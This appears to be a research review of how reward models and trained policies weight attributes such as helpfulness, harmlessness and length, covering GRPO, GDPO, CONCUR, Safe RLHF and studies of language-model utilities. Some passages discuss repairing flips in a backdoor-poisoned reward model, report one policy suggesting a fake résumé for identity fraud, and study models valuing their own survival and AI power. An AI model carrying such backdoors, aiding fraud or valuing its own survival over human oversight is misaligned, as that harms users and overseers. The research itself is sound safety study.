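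A small classifier could use these features to tell altered pairs from the originals. On reworded HH-RLHF pairs, its accuracy was 92–95%, compared with 51–56% using raw activations. Some of this success seems to come from recognising GPT-4o's style, since accuracy for one Skywork model fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording instead. The altered pairs were also chosen because their preference had flipped, so the classifier may have learned to detect rewording in general. Testing it on reworded pairs whose preference had not flipped would help show whether it detects the flip or only the rewording.

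As a stronger test of what caused the flips, the researchers tried to repair them in two ways. One was to suppress the 200 features that the changes had raised most. The other was to train a weighted sum of all the features and add it to the reward as a correction. The table shows the results for the poisoned model on HH-RLHF, along with a control in which they suppressed 200 random features.

| Flipped preferences restored | Rewording | Added phrases | Backdoor |
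|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the selected features | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.1% |
| Suppressing random features | 34.8% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| Learned correction | 26.6% | 92.0% | 21.3% |

The selected features are clearly responsible for the backdoor, but they did no better than random ones for rewording, so there is little evidence that a small set of features causes those flips. The researchers think rewording spreads its effects over many features, some of which also carry legitimate meaning.

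Across the four models, the learned correction restored between 81% and 100% of the preferences flipped by added phrases on HH-RLHF. When rewording caused the flips, it restored 65% in Beaver but no more than a third in the others. It also reversed between 2% and 15% of the correct preferences on unaltered pairs.

These results don't show how much of one attribute would make up for another. The study did not estimate this, and its features have no names such as helpfulness or length.

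### The best thing and the worst thing

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, measured how reward models respond to the emotional tone of words. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 about 256,000. The models had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters and included ArmoRM, two of Dorka's models and the one by Lou and colleagues. The researchers then repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

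To measure tone, they used a published word list that rates sentiment from −5 to 5. They fitted one line to the rewards of the positive words and another to those of the negative words. The slope of each line is the change in reward for one extra point of sentiment.

| Prompt | Words that tend to score higher | Steeper slope, on average | Models with this asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "greatest thing" | Positive | Among positive words | 8 of 10 |
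| "best thing" | Positive | Among positive words | 9 of 10 |
| "worst thing" | Negative | Among negative words | 5 of 10 |

For "greatest", the difference between the two slopes was statistically significant across the ten models (t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05). The paper plots the slopes but does not list their values.

A slope like this is an implicit attribute weight, so a slope that changes with the question is a change of weight. Suppose each point of sentiment adds 0.4 to the reward for "best" and subtracts 0.3 for "worst", and each step up in how common a word is adds 0.2 for both. The trade-off between sentiment and word frequency then differs in size and direction between the two questions. For "best", a word that is one point less positive must be two steps more common to earn the same reward. For "worst", a word that is one point more positive must be one and a half steps more common.

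The real models probably behave somewhat like this. Christian and colleagues found that common words tended to score higher, even after controlling for sentiment. The effect was significant in two models for the "best" prompt, five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The effect of sentiment reverses between "best" and "worst" while the effect of frequency stays positive, so the trade-off between them must change. How much it changes is harder to say, because the number of significant results is a poor guide to the size of a weight. That number varies even between "best" and "greatest", which mean nearly the same thing.

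### When should the weighting change?

Wu and colleagues distinguish robustness, which means giving similar scores when the meaning stays the same, from sensitivity, which means responding when the meaning changes. Replacing "best" with "worst" in "What is the best thing ever?" tests sensitivity because it changes the meaning. "War" is a bad answer to the original question but a good answer to the new one, so a reward model that scored cheerful words equally highly in both cases would be broken.

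Raters presumably care about how well the word fits the question, and sentiment is only a stand-in for that. Fit rises with sentiment for "best" questions and falls with it for "worst" questions, so a model could give fit the same weight in both cases and still show a sentiment slope that reverses.

Even the asymmetry is compatible with stable weights. Christian and colleagues found that, on average, reward changed more steeply across positive words when the prompt asked for the "best" and across negative words when it asked for the "worst". These are the words that fit each prompt better, so a single curved value function for fit would explain the pattern if reward rose slowly from terrible to mediocre answers and quickly from mediocre to excellent ones.

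That explanation doesn't work for every model. Nine had a steeper slope among positive words for "best", but only five had a steeper slope among negative words for "worst", so at least four models do not apply the same curve to both questions. Harmlessness training may be the reason. If a model penalises violent or obscene words whatever the question, it will give lower scores to many of the best answers to "What is the worst thing ever?".

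Scores may also span a narrower range for negative questions. Christian and colleagues used a search method to find two- and three-token answers with very high or very low scores in one two-billion-parameter model. The gap between the highest and lowest was 22.0 points for "greatest", 20.7 for "best" and 17.1 for "worst". This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a single model and the search can miss the true extremes. If every difference shrinks by the same factor, the exchange rates stay the same.

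A fairer test of framing would use two questions that call for the same judgement. Christian and colleagues describe an experiment in which people consider two holidays, one with many attractions and many drawbacks and the other unremarkable. People tend to pick the eventful holiday both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel. With only two options, cancelling one means keeping the other, so the weights on attractions and drawbacks should not depend on the question. The "best" and "worst" questions are not equivalent in this way, because a word can be a poor answer to both. Fragments of computer code scored badly for both questions, and "depends" scored well for both.

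The models were consistent when the question's wording changed but its meaning did not. In all ten, scores for the "best" and "greatest" wordings were highly correlated. But the answers were single words, and the researchers did not formally test framing on longer ones.

A reward model can also have a fault that stays the same across contexts, which a test that looked only for changes would miss. In several models, words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", were among the lowest-scoring answers to the "best" and "worst" prompts combined. "Black people" ranked around 200th on a website where people rank thousands of things and concepts against each other, but around 6,600th on average in the reward models' rankings. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses used for harmlessness training.

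### Measuring what an attribute is worth

When researchers compare different words or different answers, some other quality may explain the slope. *RATE* (2024) describes a way to estimate how much a single attribute affects the reward. A language model rewrites a response to change only that attribute, and the researchers compare the rewards before and after.

Rewriting a text to change one attribute also changes other things. In one example, the attribute is whether the text starts with a vowel, which should not matter. The original starts with a vowel, contains typing errors and gets a reward of −7.6. The rewritten version starts with a consonant and gets −5.6, so the vowel seems to lower the reward by two points. But the language model also corrected the errors. The researchers therefore have it rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and the reward stays at −5.6. Both rewritten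 versions are free of errors, so comparing them correctly shows that the vowel has no effect.

The corrected estimates differed substantially from the naive ones across several reward models, attributes and datasets. *RATE* suggests that reward models' apparent preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. Omitted-variable bias of this kind could make the weight on length seem to differ between datasets even when the model treats length the same way in both.

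Researchers could use corrected effects for two attributes to estimate how much of one offsets a given amount of the other in the reward model's score, which they can't do with accuracy or flip rates. They could then compare this exchange rate between two datasets.

The edits would have to be the same size on both datasets, because a bigger edit would have a bigger effect even at the same weight per word. "Long" could mean 300 words for a film review and 1,000 for a chatbot answer. Researchers would also need to repeat the measurement with reworded prompts to find the noise floor, as in the stability test described earlier. The expense is modest, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

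## Do fixed weights keep their effect when a model is trained on them?

A developer can apply the same weights to every prompt and still get a policy that balances the attributes differently. The training algorithm converts each response's reward into a number called an advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a stronger effect the further the number is from zero. This conversion can change how much each attribute counts. Training also tends to improve the easier attributes first.

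### What group-relative training does to a weighted sum

Many developers train language models with an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets a reward R, the weighted sum of its attribute scores. Its advantage is

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this formula loses information when the reward has several parts. Suppose a response earns one point for being correct and one for being short, and the policy writes two responses. If the first earns nothing and the second earns one point for being short, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both points instead, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, but the advantages are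 the same. Training therefore reinforces a response that is both correct and short no more than one that is only short.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a weight. Suppose both responses are correct, only the second is short, and brevity has a weight of w. The totals are 1 and 1 + w, and their standard deviation is 0.71w. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.71 and 0.71, whether w is 1 or 0.01. If one response is correct but long and the other is wrong but short, the correct one gets 0.71 for any w below 1. So with two responses and these two rewards, every weight on brevity between 0 and 1 trains the policy the same way.

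Larger groups contain more combinations, so the weight has more effect. Liu and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt in their maths experiments. But the weight still cancels in any group where only one attribute varies, such as correct answers that differ only in length. The division doesn't change the exchange rate within a group, but it does change how strongly each group influences the policy relative to other groups.

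Without the division, the two pairs of totals would give advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, but the model can then fail to learn one of the rewards. Liu and colleagues left out the division when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for making the right calls and another for using the required format. Over five runs, the model learned to make better calls but used the correct format 0% of the time, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

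### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, normalises each reward within the group before applying the weights:

A = Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − meanᵢ) / sdᵢ.

A second normalisation, over the whole batch of prompts, then keeps the overall size of the advantages steady. Before that step, the two-response example with equal weights gives these values.

| First response | Second response | GRPO | GDPO |
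|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | Wrong and short | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Wrong and long | Correct and short | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| Correct and long | Wrong and short | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

A weight no longer cancels out when only one attribute varies. If two correct responses differ only in brevity, and brevity has a weight of 0.1, their advantages are −0.07 and 0.07. In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised correct formatting to 81% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

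GDPO can't separate every combination of rewards. If three responses each earn one point, the first two for one attribute and the third for the other, then each response's two normalised rewards are negatives of each other. With equal weights they add up to zero, as in GRPO. Liu and colleagues give this example but claim that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

GDPO also changes the exchange rate from prompt to prompt. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights, and helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 in every group. Harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 among the answers to a maths question and 0.3 among the answers to a medical one. GDPO divides each score by its standard deviation, so one unit of harmlessness is worth 20 units of helpfulness on the maths question and 0.67 on the medical one. GRPO would keep the rate at 1 on both, but harmlessness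 would have almost no influence on the maths answers. A developer can therefore fix the exchange rate or the effective weights, but not both, unless the standard deviations stay the same.

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the policy writes eight correct answers to a maths question, and one scores slightly lower for length than the other seven. Before the batch normalisation, GDPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.47, whether its length score is lower by 0.5 or by 0.01. In another group, four answers get full marks for correctness and length, and four get no marks for either. Each of the wrong answers gets −1.87. A correct answer that scores 0.01 lower for length than the rest of its group can therefore get a lower advantage than a wrong answer in another group.

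The number of rewards also affects how much influence an attribute has. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, measures how closely an image follows its prompt by using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cat is present and whether it is red. The median training prompt has 17 such questions, and the longest list has 70. If a developer treated every question as a separate reward with a weight of 1, GDPO would give each the same spread as the single reward for visual appeal. Assuming that the answers to every question vary within the group, the combined spread of n questions would be √n times that of one question if the answers were unrelated, and n times if they always agreed. Prompt-following would then have between 4 and 17 times the influence of visual appeal on the median prompt, and between 8 and 70 times on the prompt with the most questions.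 Even splitting one question into two would raise the attribute's weight.

Ban and colleagues avoid this in their main method by using the share of "yes" answers as one reward. Their checklist still weights some failures more heavily, because a question about an object's colour automatically counts as "no" if the object is missing. One missing object can therefore lower the score by many points. When they trained a model without this rule, it won only 45.8% of comparisons with the full version.

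On a test set of 1,000 prompts, GDPO won 51.3% of comparisons against a plain weighted sum of the two rewards, a lead too small to rule out chance.

### Lowering a weight or adding a condition

Liu and colleagues tested whether changing a weight changes a policy's priorities. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on competition maths problems. It earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a similar run, a smaller model earned nearly all the available length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell.

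To give correctness priority, the researchers kept its weight at 1 and lowered the weight on length. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently produce more of them. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, so the weight on length relative to correctness could be halved with hardly any change in behaviour.

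Cancelled weights can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO doesn't cancel the weights and was also insensitive to them. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in difficulty. Any policy can write less, but solving harder problems takes much more training. Once nearly all the answers are short enough, a smaller weight may still keep them short.

The researchers then gave the length point only to correct answers. A policy that can't solve a problem now receives nothing for a short wrong answer, whereas the original reward gave it the length weight, w.

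| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, original length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, original length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the condition, GDPO raised accuracy instead of lowering it, and most answers still stayed within the limit. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point difference between the two GDPO models is less than a problem and a half. On the other four maths benchmarks, the condition changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points.

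The condition also made the weight more useful. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the conditional length reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of long answers rose steadily under both algorithms. The developer could then use the weight to adjust a trade-off among correct answers, and no longer needed it to protect correctness.

### The same weights on four kinds of task

Even with a condition of this kind, a weight may work better on some tasks than on others. Leng and colleagues trained language models on equal shares of maths, code, instruction-following and writing prompts. Each task had a main reward, such as a correct answer in maths or the share of tests passed in code. Each also had a length reward, and writing had a score from a reward model as well. When a response failed its task, these extra rewards could not exceed the main one. Every declared weight (the weight the developer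 writes into the reward formula) was 1.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GDPO on these weights, then repeated the training with the weight on the extra rewards set to 0 instead of 1. Dropping the extra rewards raised the average maths score by 7.9 points and lowered the average writing score by 5.3, so the same weight had opposite effects on the two scores.

Intermediate weights did not solve the problem. With a weight of 0.5 on the extra rewards, the model gained far less in maths than it did with a weight of 0. One reason is that correct maths answers all get the same main reward, so when all eight answers in a group were correct, only the length reward could rank them, and a smaller weight did not change that ranking. This was the case in 16% of the maths groups that the algorithm used late in training. In writing, by contrast, more than half of the variation in each extra reward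 went against the order set by the main reward by the end of training.

Leng and colleagues therefore keep the declared weights and change the scores. Their method, CONCUR, first normalises each reward as GDPO does. It then replaces the normalised scores for each extra reward with the closest values that satisfy two conditions. A response with a higher main reward can't get a lower extra score, and responses with the maximum main reward must get equal extra scores.

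Suppose three pieces of writing have main rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and normalised length scores of −1.1, 0.8 and 0.3. The last two length scores are in the opposite order to the main rewards, so CONCUR replaces both with their average, 0.55. Length can still count against the weakest piece, but it can't favour the second over the third. For maths, the second condition means length no longer affects the ranking of correct answers within a group.

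| Average benchmark score, Qwen3-4B | Maths | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO, all weights 1 | 41.3 | 62.3 |
| GDPO, extra rewards at weight 0 | 49.2 | 57.0 |
| CONCUR, all weights 1 | 48.8 | 68.6 |

CONCUR also beat GDPO on each of two other models, by an average of more than four points across 15 benchmarks. For one of them, OLMo-3-7B, dropping the extra rewards still gave better results in maths and code. The writing scores come from the same LLM judge that provided the main reward for writing in training, and the gains were smaller with a second judge. The benchmarks don't measure brevity, so a method that gives length less influence has an advantage on them.

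### Weights that change during training

Some training methods change the weights on purpose. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) use one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The developer sets a limit on average harm instead of choosing a weight for it. The policy maximises

helpfulness − λ × harm,

and the multiplier λ changes during training according to

ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α · λₖ · (average harm − limit),

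where k counts the updates and α sets the size of each step. If average harm is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. If it is below the limit, λ falls.

Suppose λ starts at 1, α is 0.1, and average harm stays 0.5 above the limit. After one update λ is 1.05, and after ten it is 1.94. When the two weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the weight on avoiding harm has risen from 0.50 to 0.66. It rose because average harm stayed above the limit, not because anyone changed their mind about how much helpfulness a given harm is worth.

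The same λ applies to every prompt in the batch. If the developer adds more risky prompts and average harm goes up, λ rises for the medical and maths prompts too. Two training runs with the same limit can therefore have different exchange rates at the same stage. The limit applies to average harm, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others.

Other methods adjust weights to use training time better. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) proposes two. One adjusts the weights based on how much the policy expands the range of trade-offs it can achieve. The other uses the gradients, which are the directions in which each reward pushes the model's parameters.

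Leng and colleagues compared two more recent methods with GDPO. SAW multiplies each reward's weight by the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, so harmlessness loses weight as answers become uniformly safe. For example, a harmlessness reward with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would have its weight multiplied by 0.06, while a helpfulness reward with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 would have its weight multiplied by 0.5. MT-GRPO changes the weights of whole tasks, giving more weight to those on which the policy is currently weaker.

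| Change in average benchmark score compared with GDPO | SAW | MT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +0.6 | +2.8 |

Neither method helped consistently. These comparisons use one mixture of tasks, and methods that change the weights during training may work better on others. Even when these methods help, the final weights reflect what was hard for the policy to learn, so they don't show which attributes the developer considers most important.

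### Policies that take the weights as input

The methods so far build one trade-off into each trained model. A developer who wants to offer several can train a policy to follow weights given in its prompt. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MO-ODPO, in which the prompt begins with a weight for helpfulness and a weight for harmlessness. During training, MO-ODPO draws the weights at random and samples two responses from the policy. Separate reward models score both responses without taking the weights as input, and the policy learns to favour the response with the higher weighted sum.

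Training depends on which answer wins, not on the size of its lead. In the first example, the safer answer B beats answer A whenever the weight on harmlessness is above 3/7 (about 43%), so requests for 50% and 80% harmlessness both train the policy to prefer B. The policy can learn to distinguish the two requests only from pairs whose winner changes between those weights. A pair in which one response is both more helpful and safer doesn't help the policy distinguish them, because that response wins at every weight.

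Gupta and colleagues tested the policy at 11 weight settings, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. On HH-RLHF prompts, the average scores moved along the trade-off in roughly even steps. Across the whole test set, asking for more harmlessness produced more of it, at least as scored by the reward models used in training.

The effect on a single prompt can be much less regular. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a user who asked how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity.

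| Weights requested | MO-ODPO | The same kind of prompt, trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 80% helpful, 20% harmless | Advises against it and lists the risks | Suggests creating a fake résumé |
| 20% helpful, 80% harmless | Declines and mentions fines and prison | Declines |

Both policies received the same weights, with helpfulness at 80%, but only one gave advice on committing the fraud. Behaviour therefore depends on the training method as well as the requested weights. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights in the prompt can guide the outcome but can't guarantee it.

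The choice of training weights also affects the result. On HH-RLHF, a policy trained with MO-ODPO on mostly extreme weights learned to be either helpful or harmless and could not balance the two. On a summarisation task, training mostly on balanced weights made the policy produce nearly the same trade-off whichever one was requested.

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) choose the training weights automatically. Their method, MAESTRO, puts an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the prompt and trains more often on the weights that the policy currently handles worst. Training took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model at each of 11 settings.

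This training has a larger effect than an instruction alone. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on one pair of objectives and tested it on another by changing only the instruction. Its average scores spanned a range four to five times as wide as the untrained base model's under the same instructions. On the original objectives, MAESTRO still outperformed competing methods when reward models not used in training scored its responses.

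Their published example gives the policy's answers to a question about which animals someone can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the policy lists animals. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. Raising the harmlessness weight from 50% to 100% therefore changes the answer more than raising it from 0 to 50%.

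Even when a policy maximises the weighted sum perfectly, its answers can change in jumps as the weights change. Suppose the list scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, the list with precautions scores 0.9 and 0.8, and the refusal scores 0 and 1. The list with precautions has the highest weighted score when the weight on harmlessness is between 25% and 82%. Raising that weight from 30% to 80% therefore leaves the answer unchanged, but raising it from 80% to 85% produces a refusal. On a harmless maths question, changing the weights may make no visible difference. A request for 80% harmlessness sets the rate at which the policy trades helpfulness for harmlessness, and doesn't guarantee that 80% of the answer, or 80% of answers, will be safe.

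*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the same requested weights need different treatment on different prompts. It studies a related approach, which trains one expert model per attribute and blends the experts when a user requests a set of weights. The usual method copies those weights into the blend, so a request for 40% helpfulness and 60% safety gives 40% helpfulness expert and 60% safety expert. Kong and colleagues instead tried many blends for each prompt and kept the one with the highest weighted reward. They argue that the blend can include more of the helpfulness expert on a safe prompt, because the answers are already safe, but needs more of the safety expert on a risky prompt.

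On a set of safety-related prompts, choosing the blend separately for each prompt raised the weighted reward by 13.1% with 40% of the weight on helpfulness and 60% on safety. On a summarisation task, the largest gain was 24.7%. These figures are upper limits, because picking the best of many blends after seeing their scores also favours responses that scored well by chance. On the summarisation task, for example, the gain was 19.0% at one setting with all the weight on a single attribute, even though the usual method already used the expert trained for that attribute. On the safety-related prompts, the gain was only 1.5% with all the weight on safety and 6.4% with all of it on helpfulness, so much of the larger gain at mixed weights probably comes from differences between prompts.

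Unlike a fixed blend, a policy that takes the weights as input can respond to those differences, because it also receives the user's question. It can learn that 80% harmlessness means adding a licence reminder to an answer about hunting but refusing a question about fraud.

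## Do language models trade values off the same way in every deployment context?

The choices of a trained language model also imply trade-offs. If a model chooses many times between lives saved and sums of money, researchers can estimate how much money it treats as equal to one life, whether or not it was trained with a multi-attribute reward. Such studies do not measure a reward model's weights, because most of them compare states of the world rather than answers scored for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the trade-offs could come from any stage of training. "Preference" here means only that a model picks one option more often than another.

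### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the best-known case that language models have stable values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness. They then asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because many models favour one letter when they have no clear preference.

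The researchers then gave each outcome x a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The chance that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the figure falls to 69%.

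The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities N of the same good and fitted a curve,

U(N) = a ln N + b.

One unit of good X is then worth exp((b_X − b_Y)/a_Y) units of good Y. By this method, GPT-4o traded about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

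To check stability, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors and relabelled the options. They also put the questions after a long software task. The utilities from these versions were highly correlated in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models they tested.

However, a high correlation is weak evidence for stable exchange rates. If a_Y is 1, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a utility gap of 2.3, and a rate of five to one to a gap of 1.6. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so a shift of 0.7 in a few of the 500 outcomes would hardly affect the correlation, but it would halve the exchange rate. The software task was also unrelated to the choice, so it tested whether earlier text distracts the model, not whether the model chooses differently when the choice is part of its task.

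### Five deployment contexts

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) presented choices as part of a writing task. Before each question, they told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). After the options, they told it to reason within that context before choosing. A fifth, neutral context contained only the question. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning, but the main patterns also appeared when it had to answer immediately.

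In one experiment, the five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as vibes and life expectancy. In the other, they chose between 50 outcomes concerning human lives, animals, money, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own survival. Each model made 126,000 choices about countries and 122,500 about outcomes, for a total of over 1.2 million across all five models.

The rankings of the 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one context was 2.47 times the rate in another.

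| Model | Outcomes that changed rank between at least two contexts | Largest exchange rate divided by smallest, median pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

The smallest model was the most stable across contexts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least stable. Fewer of the smallest model's rank changes were significant, and its exchange rates varied least. Noisy choices could explain the first result but not the second, because noise would make exchange rates vary more. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent may still hold within any one context.

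### How all three figures can be true

The correlation is high because the 50 outcomes differ so much. Every context puts curing Alzheimer's disease far above owing money, and these large gaps dominate the correlation. For two rankings of n items, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places an item moves. With 50 items and a ρ of 0.96, the average of d² is about 17, so a typical outcome can move about four places. The average move in the study was 2.5 places.

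The 60.8% figure includes every outcome whose rank differs significantly between any two of the five contexts, so an outcome can qualify on any of ten pairs. For a single pair of contexts, 21.9% of outcomes changed rank significantly.

Exchange rates between outcomes can change even when their ranking doesn't. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and defined the exchange rate between two outcomes as the ratio of their utilities. Suppose that in a news article, saving a life has a utility of 4 and gaining $1 million has a utility of 2, while in a Reddit post the utilities are 3 and 2.5. Saving a life ranks first in both contexts, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.2.

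This definition makes the rates sensitive to the reference point, "no change". If two outcomes have utilities of 3 and 1, and a new context raises "no change" by 0.5 relative to everything else, the utilities become 2.5 and 0.5. The ratio rises from 3 to 5, although the gap between the two outcomes is still 2. A ratio also becomes extreme when the lower utility is near zero. On average across the models, the largest rate was at least 38 times the smallest for the most variable 5% of pairs.

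Random error contributes too, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. Errors of about 40% in each estimate would produce a typical factor of 2.5 even if context had no effect. Each outcome appeared in 980 choices per context, so most errors were probably much smaller. The median is therefore better evidence of real change than the extreme values.

The ratios also can't be read as prices unless utility rises in proportion to money. Trhlik and colleagues found that the exchange rate between human lives and large sums of money varied by a factor of 1.89, and they conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, which follows only under that condition. If each tenfold increase in money instead adds one point of utility, so that $1 million has a utility of 6 points, then $1 billion has a utility of 9. When the utility of a life rises from 6 points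 to 9, its ratio to the utility of $1 million rises by half, but its monetary equivalent rises a thousandfold.

### Which choices moved, and compared with what?

Outcomes about animals moved most, by 3.1 places on average, followed by human lives at 2.9. World events, which include nuclear war, moved only 1.4 places. Some changes concern choices that safety researchers care about. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions tested. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

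The changes were also systematic. Comparisons that involved the Reddit context produced 39% larger rank shifts than the others. In the country experiment, all five models favoured the Global South more than their average in vlog scripts, and the Global North more than their average in the neutral context. The bare question is therefore itself a context, and its results are a poor estimate of the average across the others.

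Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B to test whether ordinary variation in prompts could explain such shifts. They paraphrased the questions and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |
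| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |

Temperature had no clear effect, since a test at the 5% level flags about 5% of comparisons by chance. Context affected far more comparisons than wording did. This analysis covers only one model's country rankings and does not provide a noise floor for the exchange rates between outcomes.

Wording affects some choices more than others. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two baby names, two numbers or two fictional cities, using 50 paraphrases of one question. They measured how often the models chose an option with a given feature. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, chose a name starting with a vowel over one starting with a consonant 76% of the time. For all 21 combinations of feature and option type that they tested on this model, this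 rate varied across paraphrases by more than chance would explain, and some paraphrases reversed a preference.

Some of these paraphrases changed the question. When asked which name it would "put first", the model usually gave the one that came first alphabetically. But a request to identify the "preferred option", which had no obvious difference in meaning, was also an occasional outlier. Almost nothing was at stake in choosing between the names, so a slight influence could decide the choice. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes range from trivial to catastrophic, which makes their overall ranking much harder to disturb. Their high correlations are therefore compatible with the reversals between baby names.

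### One ranking or several?

Even within one context, a model may not have a single set of trade-offs. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

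If choices come from one ranking plus independent noise, they must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than a single noisy ranking would produce. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations remained when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

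This condition is stricter than having no cycles. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time, there is no cycle, but 70% is too low to meet the condition. Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles, but a model with few cycles can still violate the condition.

A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such choices. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

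- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but averaging them produces a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings,

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ].

Here πₖ is the share of choices that follow ranking k, θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ranking, and αₖ is the chance of a random pick. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

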